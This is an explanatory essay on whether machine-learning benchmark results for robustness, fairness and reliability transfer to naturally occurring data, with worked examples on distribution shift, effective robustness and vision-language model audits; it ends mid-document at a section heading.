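# Do robustness, fairness and reliability results hold on realistic data?

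## What makes test data realistic, and what it means for a result to transfer

A machine learning model is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Developers fit the model to one set of examples, the training data, and then measure its performance on a separate set, the test data. If it does well, they may call it accurate, robust, fair or reliable, and hospitals, banks and regulators act on those claims. Most of these tests use a curated benchmark, a fixed test set whose examples somebody selected, cleaned or wrote for testing. Once deployed, the model is used on naturally occurring data, meaning photographs, forms, scans and messages that come from ordinary activity and that nobody made or altered for a test. Benchmark results do not always hold on such data, and much research since about 2010 has examined when they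 do.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces the practice of judging models by a shared test to the late 1980s, when the US defence research agency DARPA needed to know whether the AI projects it funded were making progress. DARPA chose concrete problems with public training data and scored every entrant on withheld examples. This method works well for comparing entrants, but predicting how a model will perform in a clinic or on somebody's phone is more demanding.

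### One distribution or two

Take a classifier, a model that assigns a label Y (say, "oak") to an input X (a photograph). A distribution gives the probability of every possible pair of input and label. Standard theory assumes that training examples, test examples and all future examples are independent draws from one distribution. It then relates two quantities:

- test error = wrong answers on the test set ÷ number of test examples
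- expected error = probability of a wrong answer on a fresh draw from the distribution

Users care about a model's expected error, which nobody can observe directly. By the law of large numbers, the test error approaches the expected error as the test set grows, provided the developers did not fit or tune the model on the test examples. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) observe in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* that estimating expected error from test error underlies "essentially all empirical evaluations in machine learning".

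Researchers test models on data from the training distribution far more often than on data from elsewhere. *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 200 papers from leading conferences on computer vision and language processing. Of the 195 that evaluated a model, 175 used test data from the same distribution as the training data and 53 used test data from elsewhere, with some using both.

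A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained or first tested on and the data it encounters later. *Shift Happens* (2021) defines this formally as P_old(X, Y) ≠ P_new(X, Y), where P(X, Y) is the joint probability of input and label. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) follows a 2012 review by Moreno-Torres and colleagues in classifying shifts by which part of the distribution has changed.

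In covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and label, P(Y|X), stays the same. For example, a plant-recognition app tested on summer photographs may receive photographs of bare twigs in November, but the correct label for any given photograph is the same. In prior probability shift, the frequency of the labels, P(Y), changes while the inputs within each class, P(X|Y), look the same. In January, more of the people who cough have flu than in June, but flu patients cough the same way in both months. In concept shift, the relation between input and label itself changes. A model that sorts rental adverts into "cheap" and "expensive" will make mistakes after a few years of rising rents, because a flat that used to be expensive can now be cheap at the same price.

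Prior probability shift can make a model's positive predictions less reliable without changing its accuracy. A diagnostic model that flags 90% of ill patients and clears 90% of healthy ones is 90% accurate however many patients are ill. On a test set where half are ill, 90% of its flags are correct. In a clinic where 5% are ill, 1,000 patients produce 45 correct flags and 95 false ones, so only about a third of flags are correct. If the clinic knows the new frequency, it can correct for the change using Bayes' theorem, and *Shift Happens* describes an adjustment of this kind. This correction doesn't work for concept shift, because the relation between inputs and labels has changed in a way nobody has yet measured.

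*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points out that the same change can satisfy the definitions of both covariate and prior probability shift unless the definitions include an extra clause to separate them. For example, adding more dogs to a set of cat and dog photographs that no one could confuse changes both the label frequencies and the distribution of inputs, but the correct label for any given photograph stays the same.

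Groh (2022), in *Identifying the Context Shift between Test Benchmarks and Production Data*, makes the more basic objection that all of these categories compare two finished datasets without explaining why they differ. He proposes instead the concept of "context shift", a meaningful change in how people create, collect and curate data. He names three sources: the new data may include people whom the old data left out, somebody may have tampered with the inputs, or time may have passed, as when a collection of phone pictures from before 2010 contains only flip phones. To find such changes, Groh suggests that developers ask whom the task is for, where and when it takes place, why anyone does it, and how they measure success.

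An analyst with two datasets can estimate the distance between them, but a full account of context shift would require knowledge of the whole population and how it changes over time, which Groh concedes is rarely available. The formal types help analysts decide which repair could succeed, while the questions about context help them find a problem before anyone has collected the second dataset.

### Robustness, fairness, reliability

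A model is robust if its performance holds up under a stated change in the data. Liu, Chaudhary and Wang (2023), in *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning*, insist that any study of robustness must specify what the model is robust against. Their example is a classifier that separates sea turtles from tortoises. Most sea turtle pictures have blue water in the background, so the model may learn to identify sea turtles by the water. The association between water and sea turtles is a spurious correlation, meaning one that helps prediction in one dataset and fails in another. A model that relies on it could be robust to blur and still fail on a picture of a sea turtle on land.

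In most tests, a model is fair if a chosen error rate is similar for different groups of people, and the fairness gap is the difference in that rate between two groups. Liu and colleagues also count discrimination in outcomes, such as who gets a loan.

Reliability means that a model works consistently across cases and runs, and that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Papers use the term differently, so two papers can both report "reliability" without sharing any measurement. *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026) treats reliability as the part of robustness that concerns accidental noise, such as camera shake or data-entry errors, and reserves "resilience" for deliberate manipulation. Researchers at Princeton University, commenting in 2026 on a draft evaluation guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST),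 made reliability a separate goal from accuracy and measured it on 14 leading models with twelve metrics borrowed from safety-critical engineering.

### Five respects in which a test can be realistic

Test data can be unrealistic because its inputs are artificial. Groh notes that benchmarks of facial expressions consist mainly of posed faces, which differ from spontaneous expressions. Language-model benchmarks have the same problem on a larger scale. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 of them. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and about 41% relied at least in part on constructed ones, such as questions about the beliefs of characters in an invented conversation.

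Labels can be unrealistic even when the inputs are genuine. ImageNet, the photograph collection that dominated computer vision in the 2010s, gives every picture exactly one of 1,000 labels. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite an estimate that about a fifth of the pictures have several plausible labels. ImageNet's makers also discarded pictures on which the human labellers disagreed, which made the labels cleaner but removed many of the cases that people find hard.

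Realism also depends on the mix of cases, meaning the share of the data that each kind makes up. ImageNet's organisers added 90 breeds of dog to make the contest harder, which is sensible for a contest but unlike the mix in anyone's own photos. A skewed mix can also hide a failure, even if every photograph is authentic. Groh recalls an audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, who found that the usual face benchmarks consisted mostly of light-skinned people. Commercial systems that guessed gender from a face were wrong for fewer than 1% of light-skinned men and up to 35% of dark-skinned women.

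A model in use is also part of a larger system, which can include a threshold that turns its score into a decision, other software, and staff who can overrule it. Language models often run inside scaffolding, code that lets them plan steps and call tools. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between test formats, and that the size of the gap cannot be predicted from one format alone. A developer who tests only the bare model, or only with multiple-choice questions, can misjudge how safe the finished product is.

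Finally, realistic test data has to reflect the people who use the system, including those who attack it. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) lists eight ways a simulated chatbot user can differ from a real one: intent, feedback to the chatbot, emotion, what users disclose about themselves, what they already know, how much they write, how complex their language is, and their errors. A simulated user who writes tidy paragraphs and never loses patience is easy to serve. A fixed test set also cannot reproduce the way attackers change their methods when a defence works.

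### Curated does not mean unrealistic

It is tempting to treat "curated" and "unrealistic" as synonyms. Some cases show why that fails.

A curated test set can still have real inputs. Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet from ordinary photographs and checked each label by hand, so its labels are probably better than most users will ever have. Models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on it than on the original, but the old scores almost came back when the researchers kept only the easiest pictures from their candidate pool. Checking the labels did not settle the mix of pictures, which depended on small choices about which ones to keep.

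The test set ImageNet-A contains only natural photographs that one particular model misclassified. The photographs are unedited, but the mix of images doesn't match any real setting, and the model used to select them has zero accuracy by construction. Such a set is useful for finding weaknesses, but its error rate doesn't estimate the error rate in use.

A log of real chats from three years ago is the reverse case, because the data occurred naturally but are now out of date. No one selected or cleaned the chats, and the inputs, the mix and the people were all authentic at the time. Since then, people have learned to ask for different things, and some correct answers have changed, such as who holds an office or which version of a program is current. Each follow-up message in the log also responds to what an older model wrote, so it may make no sense after a new model's reply.

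"Realistic" is therefore incomplete on its own, much as "robust" is. It needs a respect, a use and a date.

### Transfer of the score, the ranking and the benefit

A test result transfers if it also holds on other data. The result may be a score, a ranking of models, or the benefit of a method, and one of these can transfer without the others. In the following invented example, every score falls but the ranking stays the same.

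| | Original test set | New test set |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 78% |
| Model B | 84% | 70% |

Anyone who planned around 90% has a problem. Anyone who only had to choose between the two models chose correctly.

In the next example, also invented, the developers of model B add a new training method.

| | Original test set | New test set |
|---|---|---|
| Model B without the method | 84% | 70% |
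| Model B with the method | 88% | 70% |
| Gain | 4 points | 0 points |

Model A still leads on both sets, so the ranking of A over B survives. The method's benefit has gone.

For image classifiers, rankings have transferred much better than scores. Recht and colleagues found the order of models almost unchanged on their new photographs. Salaudeen and Hardt built *ImageNot* (2024), a dataset as large as ImageNet but deliberately unlike it in other ways. They trained and tested the main model designs of the ImageNet years on it. The designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, and each improved on its predecessors by a similar relative amount.

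The evidence is mixed on whether benefits also transfer. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) adapted 19 network designs to each of six datasets that organisations had collected for a practical purpose, such as spotting leaf disease or eye damage from diabetes. On four of the six, designs newer than VGG, a network from 2014, brought little or no gain. Among the stronger models, one extra point on ImageNet went with at most about 0.05 extra points on those four tasks. The gain was larger for pictures from wildlife cameras (0.11) and microscope images of proteins (0.29).

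Fang and colleagues found that the eye-disease task still had room for improvement, so a ceiling on the task does not explain the flat line there. The best contest entry scored 0.936, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the clinicians, while their own best submissions reached 0.896. Richer image alterations during training improved results, but newer designs did not. The study covers models that developers retrain for each task, so it does not show what happens to a finished model when its data shift.

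Stable rankings also depend on conditions that ImageNet happened to meet. *Position* (2025), a paper against giving AI systems tests designed for humans, notes that rankings are stable only when all the models had the same training data. Language model developers train on different data and seldom disclose it. An essay in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, adds that many language benchmarks merge dozens of tasks into one ranking, and that adding a few weak models can then reorder the leaders. Even without these problems, the order of close competitors can depend on which test cases are used. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that in a 2017 contest to predict how teenagers' lives would turn out, redrawing the test cases at random changed the winner for school grades more than half the time.

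### From benchmark to use, premise by premise

Imagine a delivery firm that reads that model A detects pedestrians correctly in 92.5% of benchmark images, against 89% for model B. The firm concludes that A will be right 92.5% of the time on its own vans, and buys it. The conclusion follows only with help from four premises:

1. The benchmark has enough cases for the score to be more than luck.
2. Its cases are representative of those the vans will meet.
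3. The relation between an image and its correct answer is the same on the road as in the benchmark.
4. The score measures what matters to the firm.

A test needs enough cases to show that a difference is unlikely to be chance. With 200 independent test images, the 95% margin of error around an accuracy of 92.5% is nearly four points either way, so A's lead over B could be chance. With 10,000 images, the margin is about half a point. Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. NIST's *New Report* (2026) also distinguishes accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. Two language models can differ clearly on the benchmark's questions but not across the wider population, which is what the firm is asking about.

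Adding more images of the wrong kind does not make a test set more representative. Suppose A is right on 95% of daytime images and 70% of night images, and B on 90% and 80%. If the benchmark has nine daytime images for every night image, A scores 92.5% and B 89%, the figures the firm read. If the vans do half their driving at night, A falls to 82.5% and B to 85%, so B ranks higher although neither model has changed. The firm could easily have calculated this if it had known the separate scores. Hutchinson and colleagues found that papers rarely broke their scores down in this way.

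This kind of reweighting works only while the correct answers stay the same. If a new safety rule makes the firm count people on electric scooters as pedestrians, the same image has a new correct answer. The firm then can't calculate the model's error rate from the old labels and has to label new images.

The premise about what matters is the hardest to check with statistics, because it concerns the choice of measure. Plain accuracy gives every mistake the same weight, but a driver cares far more about missing a pedestrian in the road than one on the pavement, an example Hutchinson and colleagues also use. A score can stay level while the product gets worse. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes language models that researchers had tuned to sound warm. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing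 conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores barely differed from those of the more dependable versions.

Freiesleben and Zezulka, borrowing from the theory of educational testing, compare such an argument to a bridge that collapses if any one span fails. For a purchase like the firm's, they would also require that the decision serve the buyer's goal, treat groups of people fairly and have no harmful side effects on the wider system. Hutchinson and colleagues observe that even careful evaluations tend to test one step of the argument and assume the others hold. Some robustness studies, for instance, reject the assumption that test data match the data in use but still count every error as equally bad.

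## Robustness to artificial changes and to natural ones

The easiest way to test an image classifier's robustness is to alter the photographs in its test set. A developer can add noise, blur or artificial snow to thousands of pictures in minutes and keep the old labels, because the pictures still show the same objects. A synthetic shift is a difference made by deliberately altering existing examples like this. A natural shift is a difference between sets of unaltered data, such as photographs from two countries. Testing robustness to a natural shift takes far more work, because somebody has to find and label new pictures. Researchers have therefore often tested models on synthetic shifts and concluded that the models would also be robust to natural ones.

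Robustness to artificial changes could carry over to natural ones, because real cameras do produce noise and blur, and a model that recognises a cat by its overall shape should lose little accuracy when the fur looks grainy or the background is unfamiliar. But noise changes almost every pixel without changing the cat's breed or pose, the lighting or the room, and a natural shift can change all of these in a sharp image.

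The standard synthetic test is ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published in 2019. It applies 15 corruptions, including noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, to ImageNet's test photographs at five strengths. Other tests use adversarial changes, which are tiny alterations that an algorithm calculates to make a particular model fail.

### Separating robustness from accuracy

Suppose that model A's accuracy falls from 80% on the standard test set to 75% on a shifted one, and model B's from 90% to 76%. B is right more often on both sets, but it loses 14 points where A loses 5. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, use this pair to show that shifted accuracy on its own is a poor measure of robustness, because a model can score well on the shifted set simply by being good at the task. They compare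 each model with what an ordinary model of the same standard accuracy would achieve. Effective robustness is the difference:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁(f) is the standard accuracy of model f, acc₂(f) is its shifted accuracy, and β is the baseline function that predicts shifted accuracy from standard accuracy.

To fit β, the researchers took only standard models, meaning those that developers had trained on the usual ImageNet training set without any special robustness method. They converted each model's two accuracies to the logit scale, where an accuracy x becomes ln(x / (1 − x)), the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. This scale stretches the two ends, so that a rise from 98% to 99%, which halves the errors, counts for more than a rise from 50% to 51%. On it the models fell close to a straight line, a pattern called accuracy on the line. The researchers fitted that line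 by linear regression and converted its predictions back to percentages. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, write the result as

β(x) = expit(w · logit(x) + b)

where expit is the inverse of logit, and w and b are the slope and intercept of the line.

In a hypothetical baseline with w = 1 and b = −ln 2, the shift halves the odds of a right answer. For an ordinary model with 80% standard accuracy, the odds fall from 4:1 to 2:1, which is 66.7% accuracy. For one with 90%, they fall from 9:1 to 4.5:1, or 81.8%.

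| | Standard accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Invented baseline β | Effective robustness ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 75% | 66.7% | +8.3 points |
| Model B | 90% | 76% | 81.8% | −5.8 points |

By this baseline, A does better on the shifted data than expected from its standard accuracy, and B does worse than expected from its own. B still gets more answers right on the shifted data, so it is the better choice if only accuracy there matters.

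For this reason Taori and colleagues add a second measure, for judging methods that are meant to make a model more robust. If f′ is the model after the method and f is the same model before it, relative robustness is

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

If a developer made A by applying such a method to B, effective robustness would rise from −5.8 to +8.3 points, but τ would be 75 − 76 = −1 point. The method would have lowered standard accuracy by ten points and shifted accuracy by one. A useful method needs both ρ and τ to be positive.

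### A test of 204 ImageNet models

Taori and colleagues ran 204 ImageNet models through 213 test conditions. Among the models were 78 standard ones, 86 with some robustness method, and 30 whose developers had used much more training data. The synthetic conditions included 38 kinds of corruption and several adversarial attacks. There were seven natural shifts:

- ImageNetV2, the new ImageNet test set that Recht and colleagues built.
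- ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects at unusual angles and against varied backgrounds.
- Single frames from two collections of video clips, which make two shifts.
- The same two collections scored more harshly, so that a model passes only if it is right on every one of up to 20 similar neighbouring frames.
- ImageNet-A, the collection of photographs that one particular model had misclassified.

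"Natural" here means only that nobody edited the pictures. The scenes could still be staged, as in ObjectNet, where the objects were posed. People had checked the labels in all these datasets, and a separate experiment found that humans do about equally well on ImageNet and ImageNetV2. Wrong labels or pictures that are impossible to classify therefore can't explain most of the models' drop in accuracy.

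Effective robustness to synthetic shifts was a poor predictor of effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for none, was 0.24 for image corruptions and −0.05 for adversarial attacks. Robustness to some individual corruptions correlated more strongly with robustness on ImageNetV2 than the average across all corruptions did. For brightness changes, the correlation was 0.56 in one version of the test. But training a model on pictures with altered brightness did not make it more robust on ImageNetV2, where its effective robustness was −0.28 points.

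The match was much closer for neighbouring video frames, where robustness to adversarial attacks had correlations of 0.84 and 0.70 with robustness on the two collections. Neighbouring frames show the same scene with slight differences, and adversarial training, which uses adversarially altered pictures, prepares a model for roughly this kind of change. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one collection and 4.9 on the other, but their relative robustness was negative. For models based on ResNet-50, a widely used network, it averaged −8.5 and −0.7 points. As in the invented case of A and B, the ResNet-50 without adversarial training was right more often, even on the hard video test.

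Robustness methods based on altered pictures sometimes helped. ImageNet-R is a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet's objects. Combining the altered-picture methods DeepAugment and AugMix gave an effective robustness of 11.2 points on it, but DeepAugment gave none on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. Training on JPEG-compressed pictures improved both ρ and τ on single frames from one of the video collections. A synthetic method may therefore help with one natural shift and not another, and its score on corrupted pictures doesn't predict whether it will help.

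Results on ImageNet-A differed from those on the other sets. Its makers had selected pictures that ResNet-50 got wrong, and models weaker than ResNet-50 scored close to chance. Above that level, each extra point on ImageNet came with at least 8 more on ImageNet-A. Later models therefore appeared to be far more robust, but much of their gain came from no longer sharing ResNet-50's mistakes.

Training on larger and more diverse data was the only approach that helped on several natural shifts, and it helped unevenly. On ImageNetV2 and similar sets, a model trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, and several trained on a billion Instagram pictures had 1.5. One model trained on Google's internal collection of 300 million images had 1.1 points, but another trained on the same collection had −0.23. In the best case, the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 shrank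 from 8.6 points to 7.5. The researchers also trained models on random fractions of ImageNet, as small as one thirty-second. Accuracy fell but effective robustness stayed the same, which suggests that what a bigger dataset contains matters more than its size.

### Street scenes in real weather

Five years later, a study of street scenes seemed to contradict these results. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) tested semantic segmentation models, which label every pixel of a picture as road, car, pedestrian and so on. All the models were trained on street photographs from the Cityscapes dataset. The researchers scored them on Cityscapes pictures with the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions applied at medium strength, and on ACDC, a set of real driving photographs taken at night or in fog, rain or snow.

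| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation between scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

The results of Agnihotri and colleagues do not support their conclusion that researchers need not photograph bad weather. They base it on the overall correlation of 0.759, which means that the synthetic score accounts for about 58% of the variation in the real one (0.759² ≈ 0.58). For fog, the share is about 12%. The frost corruption, which lays a half-transparent picture of ice over the scene, predicted performance in real fog better than the fog corruption did. A developer would therefore learn little from simulated fog about which model copes best with real fog. Changing the brightness also leaves out most of how night changes the look of a street, such as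 headlights, lit windows and deep shadow.

The overall correlation of 0.759 and the much lower 0.24 can both be right, because Agnihotri and colleagues correlated raw scores, whereas Taori and colleagues first subtracted what standard accuracy predicts. Four invented models show how much this subtraction matters. To keep the arithmetic simple, the baseline in this example is a straight line in percentages, with an ordinary model losing 20 points under noise and 10 in real fog.

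| Invented model | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under noise | Accuracy in real fog | ρ under noise | ρ in real fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 60% | 42% | 51% | +2 | +1 |
| Q | 70% | 48% | 57% | −2 | −3 |
| R | 80% | 58% | 73% | −2 | +3 |
| S | 90% | 72% | 79% | +2 | −1 |

The raw scores under noise and in fog have a correlation of 0.97, because models with higher standard accuracy score higher on both. The two columns of effective robustness have a correlation of exactly zero. A buyer can use the noise scores to choose which of these models will do best in fog, although standard accuracy gives the same ranking. But the noise scores don't help a developer predict whether a method that protects against noise will also protect against fog.

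An earlier study by Gu and colleagues found correlations near 0.95 between robustness on YouTube clips and accuracy on pictures with altered colours, but Taori and colleagues found correlations of only 0.1 to 0.5 on their own video sets. They attributed the difference partly to standard accuracy, which Gu and colleagues had not fully taken into account, and partly to their own more carefully cleaned clips. They also tested cause and effect directly with a model trained on pictures with altered colour saturation. This model lost only 1 point when saturation changed, compared with 12 for a model without this training, but on video it lost 18 points, compared with 19 for the other model.

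Standard accuracy may explain only part of the gap between the two studies. The street-scene corruptions imitate the weather in the real test pictures, while ImageNetV2 has no particular connection with noise, blur or snow. Repeating the street-scene analysis with effective robustness would show how much of the 0.759 comes from some models being better at segmentation in general. The correlation for fog is weak even without this correction.

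### Choosing better corruptions

If some corruptions predict performance under natural changes better than others, a test could consist of those. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, looked for rules for choosing them. They took 40 corruptions and measured how much training a network on one protected it against another. They then sorted corruptions with similar patterns of protection into six groups: changes of position or shape, blurs, changes of lighting, fine-grained artefacts such as noise, changes of colour, and a mixed group.

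They then built thousands of random tests from these groups and checked how well each predicted the accuracy that 21 models lost on five natural test sets. Tests predicted better when they drew on more groups, took equal numbers from each, and contained more corruptions overall. Tests with three corruptions from each of the six groups had an average correlation of 0.748 with the natural sets, against 0.702 for ImageNet-C. Most of the gain came from the natural sets of drawings and other renditions. On ImageNetV2, ImageNet-C predicted better, with a correlation of 0.857 against 0.785, and the researchers could not explain why.

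These correlations are also hard to compare with those for effective robustness, because Laugros and colleagues measured the plain fall in accuracy, which depends on how accurate a model is at the start. Under the invented baseline that halves the odds, a model falls by 13.3 points from 80% but only by 8.2 points from 90%, so the better model looks more robust even though both are on the baseline. Laugros and colleagues report checking that the models they compared had similar standard accuracies, but their set runs from the small ResNet-18 to the far larger ResNeXt-101. Their rules for mixing corruptions are sensible and easy to follow, but it is an open question whether they also improve the prediction of effective robustness.

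Another approach is to make the corruptions look more realistic. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues, 2026) compares six programs that added fog, rain, snow or darkness to 40 clear-day photographs from ACDC. Two were software libraries that apply fixed rules, and four were generative image editors that follow a written instruction. Three vision-language models, which take both pictures and text as input, then judged whether each result looked convincing and still showed the same scene. They accepted 94.8% of the pictures from the best editor, Alibaba's Qwen, and 26.3% of those from the better library. Fog was the easiest condition, with acceptance rates of about 62% and 64% for the two libraries.

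The automatic judges are not a very reliable standard. They rejected about 8% of real snow photographs and 7% of real rain photographs, perhaps because light snow or a drying road is hard to recognise. One judge accepted 99.4% of the real pictures but only 43.8% of the altered ones, while the other two accepted more than 70% of the altered ones. No people rated the pictures, so the ranking of the programs is more trustworthy than the percentages.

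A simulated effect can also look real without being useful for a test, or be useful without looking real. In the study by Ruck and colleagues, fog was the most convincing effect the rule-based libraries produced, while one library's snow convinced the judges only 3% of the time. In the study by Agnihotri and colleagues, simulated fog was a poor predictor and simulated snow predicted real snow best, although they remark that the two look different to a human eye. The studies used different software, so the comparison is only suggestive. It does fit the way the tests work, because fake-looking snow can still hide the same edges that real snow hides, and convincing fog can leave visible what real fog would hide.

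Generative editors can change the content of a scene, which the rule-based libraries almost never did. This was the judges' only complaint about two thirds of the Qwen pictures they rejected. If the editor removes a cyclist along with the sunshine, the old label is wrong, and a model that correctly detects no cyclist is marked as making an error.

### Larger and more diverse training data

In 2021, OpenAI's CLIP improved on the modest gains that extra data had brought in 2020. CLIP learned from 400 million captioned pictures and can classify a photograph by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog", without any training on ImageNet's labels. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that presented it, reports that CLIP models closed up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under natural shifts.

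*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) attributes CLIP's robustness to the make-up of its training data. Changing only the amount of data did not change effective robustness, much as in the earlier experiment with fractions of ImageNet. *Quality Not Quantity* (2022) likewise found that a different mix of training sources can raise effective robustness.

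*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found the opposite mismatch in CLIP models. They had high effective robustness on all seven natural shifts from the 2020 study but no advantage over ordinary ImageNet models on the artificial corruptions in ImageNet-C. A developer who relied on ImageNet-C would have missed the largest improvement in natural robustness of those years.

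Researchers disagree about how much of that improvement was robustness. Shi and colleagues point out that β predicts shifted accuracy from ImageNet accuracy, which is a fair baseline only for models trained on ImageNet. A model trained on other pictures will tend to do worse on ImageNet's own test set, so β predicts low shifted accuracy for it, and its actual shifted accuracy looks high by comparison. Shi and colleagues compared ImageNet models with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned pictures. The YFCC models appeared more robust when ImageNet was the standard test set, but the ImageNet models appeared more robust when the standard test set was drawn from YFCC.

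Their remedy is to predict shifted accuracy from both standard accuracies at once:

β(x, y) = expit(wₓ · logit(x) + w_y · logit(y) + b)

Here x is accuracy on the ImageNet test set and y is accuracy on a test set drawn from the other training collection. For 14 CLIP models trained on part of LAION, a huge collection of captioned pictures from the web, this method lowered average effective robustness from 5.96 points to 0.00. The models' answers had not changed, so a model that classifies sketches well is still useful for that task, but its accuracy is no longer evidence that CLIP's training makes a model better at coping with unfamiliar pictures. The method requires knowing what each model was trained on, so researchers can't apply it to commercial models whose makers keep their training data secret.

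Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, tested CLIP's ability to handle unfamiliar styles by changing its training data. They built a program that tells photographs from drawings, paintings and other renditions, and ran it on a version of LAION without duplicates. At least 7.9% of the pictures, about 16 million, were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet's training set. They then trained CLIP on 57 million pictures that were almost all natural photographs. It did markedly worse on renditions, so much of its apparent ability to handle unfamiliar styles had come from seeing those styles in training.

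The same objection applies to ImageNet-C. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) easily found blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures in LAION, so a modern model that copes with blur may have been trained on many blurred pictures. Their new test uses six distortions meant to be rare even on the web, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other small pictures, or covering it with stickers. The scores of 58 models were close together on ImageNet-C but more spread out on the new test. They also tested 19 people in a laboratory, and the best models matched or beat the best participants.

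Whether training on blurred pictures invalidates a blur test depends on the test's purpose. A scientist can no longer use blur to learn how models handle something new, but a hospital or phone maker wants a model that reads blurred pictures correctly, even if it has trained on many of them. It is hard for an artificial test to serve both purposes, because realistic corruptions have become familiar to the models, and the unfamiliar ones that replace them, such as photographs rebuilt as mosaics, rarely turn up in use.

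### Vision-language models in 2025 and 2026

Most of the recent audits concern vision-language models that answer questions about a picture. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) found these models fairly robust to many common corruptions, and suggests this is because such effects are common in their training data.

Less familiar changes still lower models' scores, and how bad a picture looks to a person is a poor guide to the size of the drop. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 openly available models, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, on 133 altered versions of two sets of questions. On MMBench, where most questions depend on the picture, strong darkening lowered scores by an average of 1.6 points. A mild "glass blur", which shuffles nearby pixels and is hardly noticeable, lowered them by 8.1 points, and turning the picture upside down lowered them by 10.3. Enlarging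 and warping caused the largest losses, up to 34 points. Saxena and colleagues suspect that such changes disrupt the small square patches into which these models divide a picture. All the alterations were synthetic, but ordinary software routinely rescales pictures, so a product can introduce this weakness itself.

Saxena and colleagues also ran the models without pictures. Scores fell by about 47 points on MMBench but only about 12 on MMMU-Pro, the other set of questions, because the models can answer many of its questions from the wording alone. One small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, even did slightly better on average with corrupted pictures than with clean ones. A model that makes little use of the picture will seem robust to any change in the picture, so a corruption test means little unless the score without pictures is also reported.

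A model's score can also stay stable while its confidence in its answers changes. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, examined the probabilities 13 models gave to each option in multiple-choice questions. Mild corruption of the pictures sometimes raised accuracy but made these probabilities worse. A model could keep the right answer with much less support for it, or switch from a wrong answer to a right one in an unstable way. Sui and colleagues selected pictures on which corruption changes the predictions, so their results show that this happens but not how often.

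*Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) is the audit closest to the original claim. It compared 22 models, including ordinary CLIP and "robust CLIP", a version with additional adversarial training. Robust CLIP's ability to withstand tiny artificial changes did not carry over to unedited photographs. It did worse than ordinary CLIP on ImageNet-A, where it got 34.2% right, and on photographs of objects with a misleading word attached, where it got 31.6%. SigLIP2, a newer family of Google models with different training data and a different training objective, did best overall. Jia and colleagues suggest that its training data may be the reason, but their comparison can't separate the effect of the data from that of the other differences.

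Their result agrees with what Taori and colleagues found for older classifiers. Both sets of photographs are unusual, though, because ImageNet-A is hard by design and few everyday objects are labelled with the wrong name. Jia and colleagues report that the two versions of CLIP have comparable accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures, so robust CLIP's disadvantage may be much smaller on most people's photographs.

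## When a better benchmark score predicts better accuracy on new data

On ImageNet, ordinary models with higher standard accuracy also had higher accuracy on new photographs, so Taori and colleagues could fit a baseline for effective robustness. If the same holds for other data, a developer can pick the model with the best benchmark score and expect it to do best on new data too. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested how general the pattern is. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to large neural networks, and ran over 100,000 evaluations.

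### Where the line holds and where it fails

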